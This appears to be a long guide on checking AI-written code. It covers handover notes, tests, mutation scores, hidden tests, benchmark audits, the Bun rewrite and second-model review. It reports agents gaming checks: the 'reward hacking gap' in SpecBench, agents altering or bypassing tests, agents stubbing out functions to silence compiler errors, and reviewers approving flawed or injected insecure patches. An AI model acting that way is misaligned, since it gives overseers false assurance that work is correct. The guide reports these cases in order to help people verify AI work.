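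Neither survey tested a particular size limit, so a team has to choose its own. Pieces can also be too small. If one reviewer sees the voucher rule and another sees the discount rule, neither may notice that the two conflict. Dividing the work does not reduce the total amount to check, so a team whose agents submit twenty small changes a day may still fall behind.

### Reading and testing the work before handing it over

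Self-review removes faults that the requester could easily have found. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed thought authors should be required to review "the code the robot wrote" before taking up a colleague's time. Authors can use AI for part of this review. In a separate question about AI review, 69% of respondents had used or seen a rule that authors run an AI review before submitting, and respondents ranked this rule as the most helpful of the AI strategies. One engineering manager repeats the AI review to check whether the author ran it.

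Some requesters, such as the operations manager, cannot read code. The manager can still enter a dozen returns into a test copy of the shop's software and check that each refund is correct. They should then tell the developer that they tested the results but did not read the code, because the developer might otherwise assume that someone had already read it.

The producer's own check, however careful, is not independent verification, because the producer brings the same misunderstandings to the check as to the request and wants the work finished. Such a check can prove little. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, every participant had to write at least five tests and confirm that their program passed them before submitting it. The programs written without a template still failed about two thirds of the hidden tests, and those written with the longer template failed about a third.

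Asking the agent to write more tests afterwards does not solve this. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) warns that tests a model writes for existing code may depend heavily on that code, as they did in the gift-voucher example. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), an AI tester caught 27 of 30 bugs when it had a written specification, but only 2 when it planned its tests without one.

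### Stating the intent

Intent covers the problem the work should solve, the reasons for solving it this way, and anything the requester deliberately left out. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents picked a vague or generic AI-written description as a reason for postponing a review, making it the most common reason. A developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) says AI-generated code is harder to review partly because "you're reconstructing intent".

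Reviewers may once have learned the intent of a change in conversation before the code arrived. In Newman and colleagues' table, 44% of respondents agreed that authors now discuss designs with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. (The paper's text gives different figures, which belong to another question.) Some interviewees said that AI makes it quick to build and try out a design, so their teams discuss it only once the code exists. One manager asks his team to write a short plan giving the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan with the change.

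An agent can write a description too, but the description may be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) points out that agents can produce misleading explanations in large numbers without anyone checking them. However, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared agents' descriptions with the code they described and found them generally coherent, with similarity scores at least as high as those for descriptions by people. But a similarity score mostly shows that the text and the code deal with the same subject. A description saying "refunds now include vouchers" would probably score well even if the code handled vouchers wrongly.

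The agent can list what it changed, while the requester writes the reasons in their own words. If the requester can't explain the reasons, the work isn't ready to hand over.

### Recording how AI contributed

Many organisations now ask authors to label AI-generated work. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In that count, 118 projects had AI policies, and about half of those required authors to disclose their use of AI.

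The developers Newman and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether labelling AI-authored work helps. One said he checks every logical condition in code written by a person, because people make mistakes there. Another said that if AI wrote the whole change, they would also ask whether it was the right change to make. Others found it hard to say how much of a piece of work was "AI-authored", or did not find the labels useful in practice.

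Experiments have found that labels affect reviewers' attention more clearly than their opinions. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment with 32 software practitioners reviewing code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated and attached an invented prompt, the instruction that had supposedly produced it. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled code, though their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough reading. Fourteen of them used the prompt as a requirement to check against or as background. The experiment did not measure whether participants found more faults, and it cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the prompt, which may have been more useful.

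Authors may worry that disclosing their use of AI will count against them. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's job title and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. Ratings were lower, however, when the author appeared to be junior.

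Almost all these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and the researchers did not check whether each one had noticed the label. In an earlier study they summarise, reviewers at a Chinese technology company rated authors who used AI as 9% less competent, but the lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Authors whose reviewers have not adopted AI therefore have a reason to hide their use of it.

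A note of which parts the agent wrote, what instructions it received and what a person changed afterwards is more useful to reviewers than a plain "made with AI" label. Where nearly everyone uses AI, that label will soon be on almost everything and give reviewers little information. The note also starts the provenance record, which shows who or what produced, checked, merged and approved the work.

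### Attaching evidence of testing

Evidence of testing should show a reviewer which cases the requester tried, the expected result of each, who decided what to expect, and the actual result. Two thirds of Rahman and colleagues' respondents want the automated tests to pass before they start reviewing an AI-generated change, and about half would postpone such a change if it alters how the software behaves but comes without tests.

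Reviewers often need more than passing tests before they will accept a change. The researchers asked how likely reviewers were to accept a change that had passed its tests but came with no further explanation. For changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does, 52% were likely to accept a person's version and only 20% an AI-generated one. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true gap may be smaller. Several respondents wanted evidence suited to the risk, such as speed measurements for a change meant to make a program faster.

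The document-signing company Docusign requires proof that code was tested before review, as well as AI labels on pull requests, according to IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)*. The article does not report how these rules affected errors.

A hand-over note puts all this in one place. For the refund rule, the operations manager might write:

| Item | Entry |
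|---|---|
| Purpose | Refund what customers paid instead of the list price. We now overpay by about £5 on each of 400 discounted items a week |
| Criteria | The six attached, agreed with the finance manager before the agent started |
| What changed | The refund calculation only |
| Left out | Exchanges, which still use the old rule |
| Use of AI | The coding agent wrote the calculation and its automated tests. Its instructions are attached. Nobody has edited the code by hand |
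| My own check | I tried 12 past returns in the test copy of the shop. I have not read the code |
| Evidence | The finance manager worked out the 12 correct refunds beforehand. Eleven matched at first. A customer who had bought three £20 shirts for £40 and returned them one at a time got back £39.99. The agent corrected this, and all 12 then matched |
| Doubts | I don't know what should happen if a voucher has expired since the purchase |
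| Contact | The operations manager, who will also deal with problems after release |

The note includes the failed test because the missing penny shows the developer where the calculation is easy to get wrong. It also names a person who will remain responsible for the change. Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 42% look for such a person before they review AI-generated work.

The developer should treat the entries as claims to check. They can confirm "The refund calculation only" in a minute by looking at the list of changed files. They can then read the code, which nobody has done yet, and try returns other than the 12, starting with an item paid for with an expired voucher.

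## Checking with tests, analysis tools and proofs

Once the operations manager has handed over the refund rule, the developer can use software for much of the checking. Tests and analysis tools are quick and can run again after every change. But they check only what somebody has set them up to check, so the developer needs to know what a pass covers.

### What each method can show

| Method | How it works | What a pass shows | What it can't show |
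|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Runs a small part of the program on a known case and compares the result with the expected one | That case works as the test's author expected | Whether other cases work, or whether the author expected the right result |
| Regression test | Repeats a test that passed before the change | The change did not break that case | Whether the new behaviour is right |
| Static analysis | Examines the code without running it | The tool found none of the mistakes it looks for | Whether the code does what the business wants |
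| Property-based testing | Generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for each | None of those inputs broke the rule | Errors that obey the rule |
| Mutation testing | Plants small faults in the code and runs the tests on each faulty copy | The tests notice the planted faults | Whether the tests expect the right results |
| Comparison with an older version | Runs both versions on the same inputs and lists the differences | The two agree wherever they should | Faults that both versions share |
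| Machine-checked proof | Software checks every step of a mathematical argument about the code | The stated property holds for every input, under the stated assumptions | Whether the property and the assumptions are the right ones |

The most familiar static analysis tool is the compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run. Many compilers would reject refund code that subtracted a date from a price, but none could determine whether the shop owes the customer £15 or £20, because both are valid amounts.

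A proof covers cases that nobody thought to test. Suppose a customer paid *P* for an order and the shop makes refunds *r*₁, *r*₂, … *r*ₙ on it. The developer might try to prove that, for every possible order,

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *P*

The proof might assume that each return reaches the refund code only once. If the payment system sends a request twice, the shop can pay twice even though the proof contains no mistake. Proofs also take more work than tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes using proofs instead of tests where a guarantee is critical and the code is suitable.

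### Three methods applied to the refund rule

The developer might start with the earlier unit test of the £15 shirt. This test catches code that still refunds the list price. It misses code that ignores vouchers, because the customer in the test paid the full £15 by card.

A property-based test can directly check one of the acceptance criteria, that refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. The tool generates thousands of orders, returns the items in different combinations and adds up the refunds. It would soon find an order like three shirts for £40, where code that rounds each share up to £13.34 refunds £40.02 in all. But it would miss the fault the operations manager found by hand, where the customer got back £39.99, because a refund that is too small doesn't break the rule. To catch that fault, the developer needs to test a second property, that a customer who returns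 everything gets back exactly what they paid.

The shop can also run the old and new code on last year's returns. The two should agree on items sold at full price and differ on discounted ones. Suppose orders from the shop's previous website store prices in pounds, newer orders store them in pence, and the new code assumes pence throughout. It would then refund 20p for a £20 jumper. The comparison would reveal this error even though nobody had thought to write a test for it. But if both versions pay twice when the payment system sends a request twice, the comparison would miss the error. Someone also needs to know which differences the shop intended.

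### Computing a mutation score

Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, each containing one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could kill them, and the score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants made − mutants that behave like the original)

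Suppose the tool makes 20 mutants of the refund code and the tests kill 14. The developer finds that 2 of the 6 survivors behave like the original, so the score is 14 / (20 − 2), or about 78%. The other 4 survivors all change lines that deal with vouchers, which shows that the tests barely cover vouchers. The developer adds a test for the shirt a customer bought with a £10 voucher and £5 by card. It kills 3 more mutants and raises the score to 17 / 18, or about 94%.

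Teams more often measure coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Coverage is easier to calculate, but a test can run a line without checking what it does. Sion and April cite research that found no strong correlation between coverage and the ability to find faults when comparing sets of tests of the same size. Agents sometimes write tests with this weakness. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 agent runs by six models. The agents' test files contained many more statements that print a value than assertions, which make a test fail if a value is wrong. Printing helps an agent see what its code is doing, but it can't alert anyone to a wrong value later.

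Scores vary a good deal between projects. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), students who wrote tests with AI help averaged 89%, compared with 91% for tests in an established code library and 79% for participants in an earlier study. The three groups worked under different conditions, so the figures are only a rough guide.

### How AI-written tests compare with people's

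Recent agents write tests that detect planted faults about as well as human-written tests do. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports average mutation scores of 75% for Claude's tests, 65% for Cursor's and 55% for Codex's, compared with 57% for human-written tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) compared Claude's tests with two collections of human-written tests, using four methods, two of them forms of mutation testing, and found them broadly comparable.

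Agents' tests can also catch faults that a project's existing tests miss. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had changed. The existing tests, in the files that the agents later edited, caught 46% of the faults, the agents' tests caught 68%, and a separate set kept for grading caught 77%. The agents' tests also caught faults that both other sets missed, about 5% of the total. But they caught only 31% of the faults planted in code that the agents did not need to change for the task, and the grading tests did no better. This is another reason to remove changes that the task does not require.

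Other results are less favourable. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about 40–50% of the generated tests were usable, and many of the rest did not compile or failed when run. It examined test generation techniques, whereas the more favourable studies examined tests written by coding agents, which can run and repair a test before handing it over.

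None of these mutation scores shows whether the tests expect the right answers. In the voucher example, the agent's code refunds £5 and its test expects £5. If a mutant refunds £10 instead, the test fails and the mutant is killed. The tests can therefore get a high mutation score even if the agent completely misunderstood the request. The tool also can't plant a fault in code that doesn't exist, so it would not reveal that the agent had left out the three-for-two offer.

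### Who should write the tests

Who works out a test's expected result matters more than who chooses its input. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared how often models' programs passed a reference set of tests with how often they passed tests generated by the same model. A model's apparent accuracy was up to 40% too high when it supplied both the inputs and the expected results, but at most 5% too high when it supplied only the inputs and a correct program supplied the results. The models are now old, but the comparison suggests that the shop can let the agent choose which returns to test as long as the finance manager works out the expected refunds.

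Tests written from the specification avoid some of the producer's mistakes. *On the risk of coding before testing* collected faulty programs from five AI models and kept, for each task, the one whose fault was hardest to detect. Tests that a model wrote after producing the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of the code caught 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Most of the models were small or cheap versions, and the selection deliberately made the faults hard to catch, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

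A specification does not guarantee good tests, however. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from specifications alone, then ran the suites on a correct human-written program and on faulty programs for the same request.

| Model that wrote the tests | Sets that accepted the correct program | Sets that rejected faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
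| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |

The figures in the last column are very uncertain because each is based on only 7 to 20 projects. The middle column is more reliable and shows a practical problem. If about half of all test sets reject a correct program, somebody has to investigate each failure to find out whether the program or the test is wrong. Some of these rejections may occur because the specification allowed several valid designs but the test accepted only one.

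Sion and April tested separation more directly by planting 46 faults in three small online services. They compared the builder's own tests with those of a verifier, another AI agent that started without the builder's conversation. The verifier detected more of the faults and found ambiguities in the specification, although it occasionally expected a wrong answer. Using a verifier from a different AI provider did not increase the number of faults detected. The builder's programs were correct before the researchers planted the faults, so the experiment shows that the builder tested too little. It doesn't show whether a second agent would make the same mistake if the builder misread a specification.

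The finance manager will write fewer tests than either agent, but can include the three-for-two offer even if the specification forgot it.

### Tests that the producer cannot see

An agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them without doing the whole job. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this by giving agents visible tests of each feature and hiding tests that combine the features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests cover three kinds of query one at a time, while a hidden test uses all three at once. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but pass rates were lower on the hidden tests. *SpecBench* calls this difference the "reward hacking gap". Some of the gap may have another cause, since combining features is harder than building them separately.

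In the shop, the visible tests might cover vouchers, the three-for-two offer and partial returns separately. A hidden test could combine them. A customer buys three £15 shirts for £30, pays £12 by voucher and £18 by card, and returns two shirts on different days. Under the criteria, each shirt is worth £10 and refunds go to the card first. The first return should put £10 back on the card, and the second should put the remaining £8 on the card and £2 on the voucher.

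Hiding the tests also stops the agent from altering them. Sion and April cite experiments in which agents changed or bypassed tests that contradicted the specification. If an agent needs visible tests, the developer should at least keep the acceptance tests where the agent has no permission to edit them.

When a hidden test fails, the agent needs enough information to correct the code. Sion and April recommend giving it the failing input, the observed result and the guarantee that the result broke, but not the test itself or a suggested repair. For example, the developer might report that the second return refunded £10 to the card, although only £8 of the card payment remained. Several such reports reveal much of what the hidden tests contain, so the developer should add new cases before relying on those tests again.

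### When the tests themselves are wrong

Hidden tests are fair only if they check what the requester asked for. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 programming problems widely used to compare AI models, shows how hard this is. Each problem comes from a fault report in a public software project. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and its fix must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the fault. The other set contains regression tests, which should pass both before and after the fix.

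OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem. It later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems.

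In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem had not specified. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the fault report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the problem had not described. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three faults.

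The audit covered problems that a strong model had often failed, so the rate of flawed problems in the whole collection is probably lower. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the collection would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated between 5% and 10%. OpenAI also found that the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the published repairs or problem descriptions from memory.

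OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers judged that checking too little was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

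Benchmark tests are harder to get right than a company's own tests, because they are used on solutions that the test writers never saw. The tests were originally written for particular repairs that developers had discussed at length, so they may not suit a different one. A company that reuses old tests to check an agent's work will have the same problem. When a test fails, the developer should check the acceptance criteria before telling the agent to change its code.

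### Passing tests and being fit to merge

A change can pass good tests and still be unfit to merge into the shared code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested how often this happens. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-generated pull requests for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a public project accepts. These four did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

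The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing the AI systems' approval rates by 68%, so a system with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half the AI-generated changes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

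The maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because they found that the change broke other code or did not solve the original problem, and tests should ideally catch these faults. The maintainers also reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem. OpenAI's audit found far more such problems, but OpenAI had selected problems that its model often failed.

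The agents had only one attempt at each change, whereas a person would normally revise the work after a reviewer objected. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot produce acceptable work. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones may do better. The maintainers also worked without the usual automated tests and were told to ignore whether a change included tests, which favoured the agents. For a company that lets no person review its code, the findings are a warning that a pass rate may overstate how much of the work is fit to use.

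### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he used AI agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in managing memory, and Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the work, and he has an interest in presenting the rewrite as a success.

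The old program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At the busiest point, about 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once, and Sumner merged a change of more than a million lines 11 days after starting. He read a lot of the code himself and had other copies of Claude review all of it, but he relied on Bun's existing tests for much of the checking.

These tests suited the task unusually well. They are written in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and the Rust versions. They also existed before the translation began, so the agents could not build their own misunderstandings into them. On Debian, a version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the change only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that the agents skipped or deleted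 none of the tests, and that he confirmed the tests were actually running.

The compiler provided another check, and at one point it listed about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner changed the agents' instructions to stop this.

Some tests failed because the new version was better. One checked that Bun returned an error for a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting, which the old version could not read. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it could read the file. Regression tests preserve old limitations along with old features, so somebody has to decide which behaviours to keep.

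The tests also missed 19 known regressions that the translation introduced, all since repaired. In one, a necessary step was inside a kind of debugging check that Rust leaves out of the version users receive, so the step ran only for developers. In another, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests evidently stayed within the new limit, but real projects exceeded it.

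Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust these tests to catch new bugs when they had missed so many old ones. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he is not a neutral critic either, but his objection is good. By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, and the tests had not stopped that version from being released.

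The translation was, however, easier to test than a new program would have been, because the tests only had to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version, including any faults, in the cases they covered. They could not show that it behaved properly in other cases, or that Bun's developers could maintain a million new lines.

Bun's developers have since added other checks. They continuously fuzz its parsers, the parts that read files, by running them on generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed repairs. The announcement of Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, also reports 1,517 additional tests from Node.js, an older program that Bun aims to be compatible with. Node.js developers wrote those tests, so the tests are less likely to rest on the Bun team's assumptions.

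### Comparing the work with the original need

Tests and proofs verify work against a statement of what it should do. Sion and April point out that these methods can't ensure that the statement matches what people need, or that the assumed conditions match those in real use. Suppose a developer proves that a shop's software always refunds the amount recorded for each returned item. Even if the proof is flawless, a customer who buys three shirts for the price of two could return one that was recorded at full price and keep the other two for the price of one.

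Trials with users can expose such mistakes because users bring problems that the developers didn't choose. Prisma, a company that runs other companies' programs on Bun, had seen memory leaks under real use, and database connections that did not recover when a paused machine restarted. It tried the Rust version on the same problems before adopting it for a public trial of its own service. Sumner quotes a Prisma employee who says the new version handled them perfectly. This is one satisfied customer's account, but it concerns problems that mattered to that customer and that Bun's own tests may never have covered.

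The shop could ask the staff who handle returns to process a day's parcels on the test copy. They might discover that a customer returning a gift has no right to the buyer's card refund, or that the confirmation email still gives the list price. The finance manager could check the refunds for any the shop would not want to pay, even if they meet the criteria.

The operations manager asked for the change to stop overpayments of about £2,000 a week, so total refunds should fall by about that much in a week with similar returns. If they fall by £5,000, the new rule probably underpays some customers, even if every test has passed. The shop can check this before release by running the old and new versions on a past week's returns, and again after release using the refunds it actually paid.

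## Checking with a second AI model

Tests catch only the mistakes somebody anticipated. An AI model that reviews the new refund code may detect a problem no test covers, such as older orders that store prices in pounds instead of pence. This review also costs much less than a developer's time. But if the reviewing model is the same as the one that wrote the code, or very similar, it may miss the same faults.

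### How a reviewing model works

Opening a pull request usually starts the review, which then goes through five steps:

1. Software sends the model the changed lines, along with instructions on what to look for.
2. The model, or several copies of it, searches for faults.
3. The system checks each suspected fault and discards those that look like false alarms.
4. It ranks the remaining findings by severity.
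5. It posts them as comments beside the lines they concern.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes such a system, where a team of agents does the searching, checking and ranking. Larger changes get more agents. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15–25.

The quality of the review depends partly on what the model can see. Many earlier systems gave it only the changed lines and a little surrounding code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's own reviewer, reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search all the code and run it. In the shop, such a reviewer could look up how the payment system records vouchers, but it would also need the acceptance criteria.

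Posting every suspicion would waste the author's time. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post findings with a high expected value, which they define as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the reviewer suspects a fault in the voucher code. The suspicion has a 40% chance of being right and would save £200 if it is. Checking it takes £10 of a developer's time, and a false alarm costs another £5 by reducing people's trust in the reviewer. Posting the comment is therefore worth 0.4 × £200 − £10 − 0.6 × £5, or £67. A comment about a misspelt note in the code might have a 90% chance of being right but save only £2, so posting it would lose the shop £8.70.

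The team must also decide what a review can block. Anthropic's system reviews pull requests but leaves approving them to a person. A team could block a merge until someone responds to a severe finding, without treating a clean review as permission to merge.

Acting on the model's findings is safer than acting on its overall verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches (small code changes) that looked plausible but were wrong. The model passed the patch in 163 reviews despite raising a specific concern about how it worked, and in 106 without raising any concern.

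### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's warnings that are right. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer catches, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Suppose a model reviews 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty:

| | Faulty changes | Sound changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Model gave no warning | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

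Its precision is 12 / 16, or 75%, and its recall is 12 / 20, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 67%.

Telling a model to report more possible faults usually raises recall and lowers precision. OpenAI chose to favour precision because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. That is sensible for a reviewer that comments on every change, but a team could favour recall for the refund rule, where one missed fault does far more harm than an hour spent on false alarms.

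### The same conversation or a fresh one

A team can arrange the review in four main ways:

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What it shares with the producer |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The request, the work and all the steps that led to it | The model and the whole history |
| Fresh conversation, same model | Whatever the team supplies | The model |
| Different model | Whatever the team supplies | Possibly some training data and some blind spots |
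| Several reviewers with separate concerns | The work and a particular question, such as whether it is secure | The model, unless the team uses several |

Having a model review its own work in the same conversation is easiest, but it makes the model too lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for programming problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They then measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. A score of 1 means that every passing patch got a higher rating than every failing one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ratings given in a fresh conversation scored 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

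This leniency was greatest for wrong patches. In another test, hidden instructions in the code had led the model to write an insecure patch, and the model was five times more likely to approve it when reviewing in the same conversation. Letting the model reason more did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not produce the bias, so where the work appears in the conversation seems to matter more than who is named as its author. The bias was also much weaker when models rated work by others, so a company that tests its reviewer on stored examples may overestimate how strict it is.

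Reviewing in a fresh conversation doesn't always find more errors, however. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. A review in a fresh conversation had an average F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original conversation. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh review's score to show a difference. Song first claimed a clear advantage over the single review, but withdrew the claim after discovering that most of the findings in one set of results appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.

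The fresh reviewer in Song's experiment saw only the finished work, not the original request. Many of the planted errors, such as internal contradictions, were visible without the request. But a reviewer who hasn't seen the request could miss a mistake in the refund rule, because code that ignores vouchers can still be internally consistent.

### A different model

Song later repeated the experiment with AI reviewers from other companies. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one fresh review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. The two reviews had only 35 errors in common, so together they found 85, or 57%. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64, or 43%.

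Putting these counts into the earlier formula for joint misses gives a correlation of about 0.31 between Claude's misses and GPT-5.4's. If the misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. The second model's review was still worth having, although the pair missed 65 errors.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a good reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the gap was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, cheap model, scored below Claude's fresh review. Scores also varied with the kind of work. Claude had the best F1 score on its own code, 41% against GPT-5.4's 37%, but on documents GPT-5.4 scored 42% and Claude 24%.

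Song's numbers are rough. The program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found, because many of Claude's reviews were in English. The same-model reviews came from the earlier experiment, whose raw records no longer exist, and the mixed pair was one of the better possible pairings. Other researchers need to repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the gain of 14 percentage points.

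Finding errors is also only half the job, because somebody then has to change the work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared programs before and after review. It counted how many failing programs the review had repaired and how many working ones it had broken:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
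| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Claude wrote better programs than GPT-5.5 on these tasks. Review by either model improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's programs worse. A team that pairs two models should therefore test which one should write and which should review. It should also rerun all the tests after each review, since a confident but mistaken comment can break working code.

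### Several reviewers with separate concerns

Giving each reviewer a narrow question can bring out knowledge that the model didn't use when writing. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked AI models to review their own code for security, using 89 programs that a mathematical tool had proved insecure. The models identified 70 as insecure. Because every program was insecure, the test couldn't measure false alarms.

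In the shop, one reviewer could look only for ways to refund more than the customer paid, and another for old orders that the new code would misread. A third could check what happens when the payment system sends a request twice. Each would report its own findings to the developer.

Reviewers should not see each other's conclusions before reaching their own. Song describes a pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director, all AI agents, handled the same task in turn. The later agents could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them.

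In a survey of developers by Newman and colleagues, 55% of respondents had used or seen AI reviews with several passes or several agents, and they ranked this among the most helpful ways to improve AI review. However, some interviewees said that the agents sometimes found the same problems. The survey did not measure whether reviews that each focused on a separate concern caught more errors than the same number of general reviews.

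### Planner, generator and evaluator agents

Some companies build the second model into the production process, so that it checks the work several times before any person sees it. In a 2026 engineering account, Anthropic describes a system with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it by clicking through it as a user would. In the first version, the generator and the evaluator agreed on criteria for each stage before the generator wrote any code, including 27 criteria for one stage. If the result fell below the required standard on any of the evaluator's measures, the generator had to try again.

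An Anthropic engineer asked both this system and a single agent to build a program that lets people design simple video games. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a working game, at more than 20 times the cost. This was one comparison, and the planner may have contributed as much to the result as the evaluator.

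A later test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the evaluator's contribution more clearly. The agents built a program for composing and recording music in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on without recording anything, which gave the generator specific faults to repair.

The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also rarely tried unusual cases. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs to find judgements they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. Even the improved version missed bugs in less obvious features. Anthropic nevertheless found it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator criticise its own work.

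With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks the generator could already do reliably, though it still helped with harder ones. A company therefore needs to reconsider its use of an evaluator whenever it changes models.

The evaluator provides little validation, because it checks the program against the planner's specification and would probably miss anything the planner left out.

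### Results from use

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI review on nearly all their own code. These are the companies' own figures for products they sell:

| Company | Self-reported result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% | How many of the comments were right |
| Anthropic | Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect | Wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking them |
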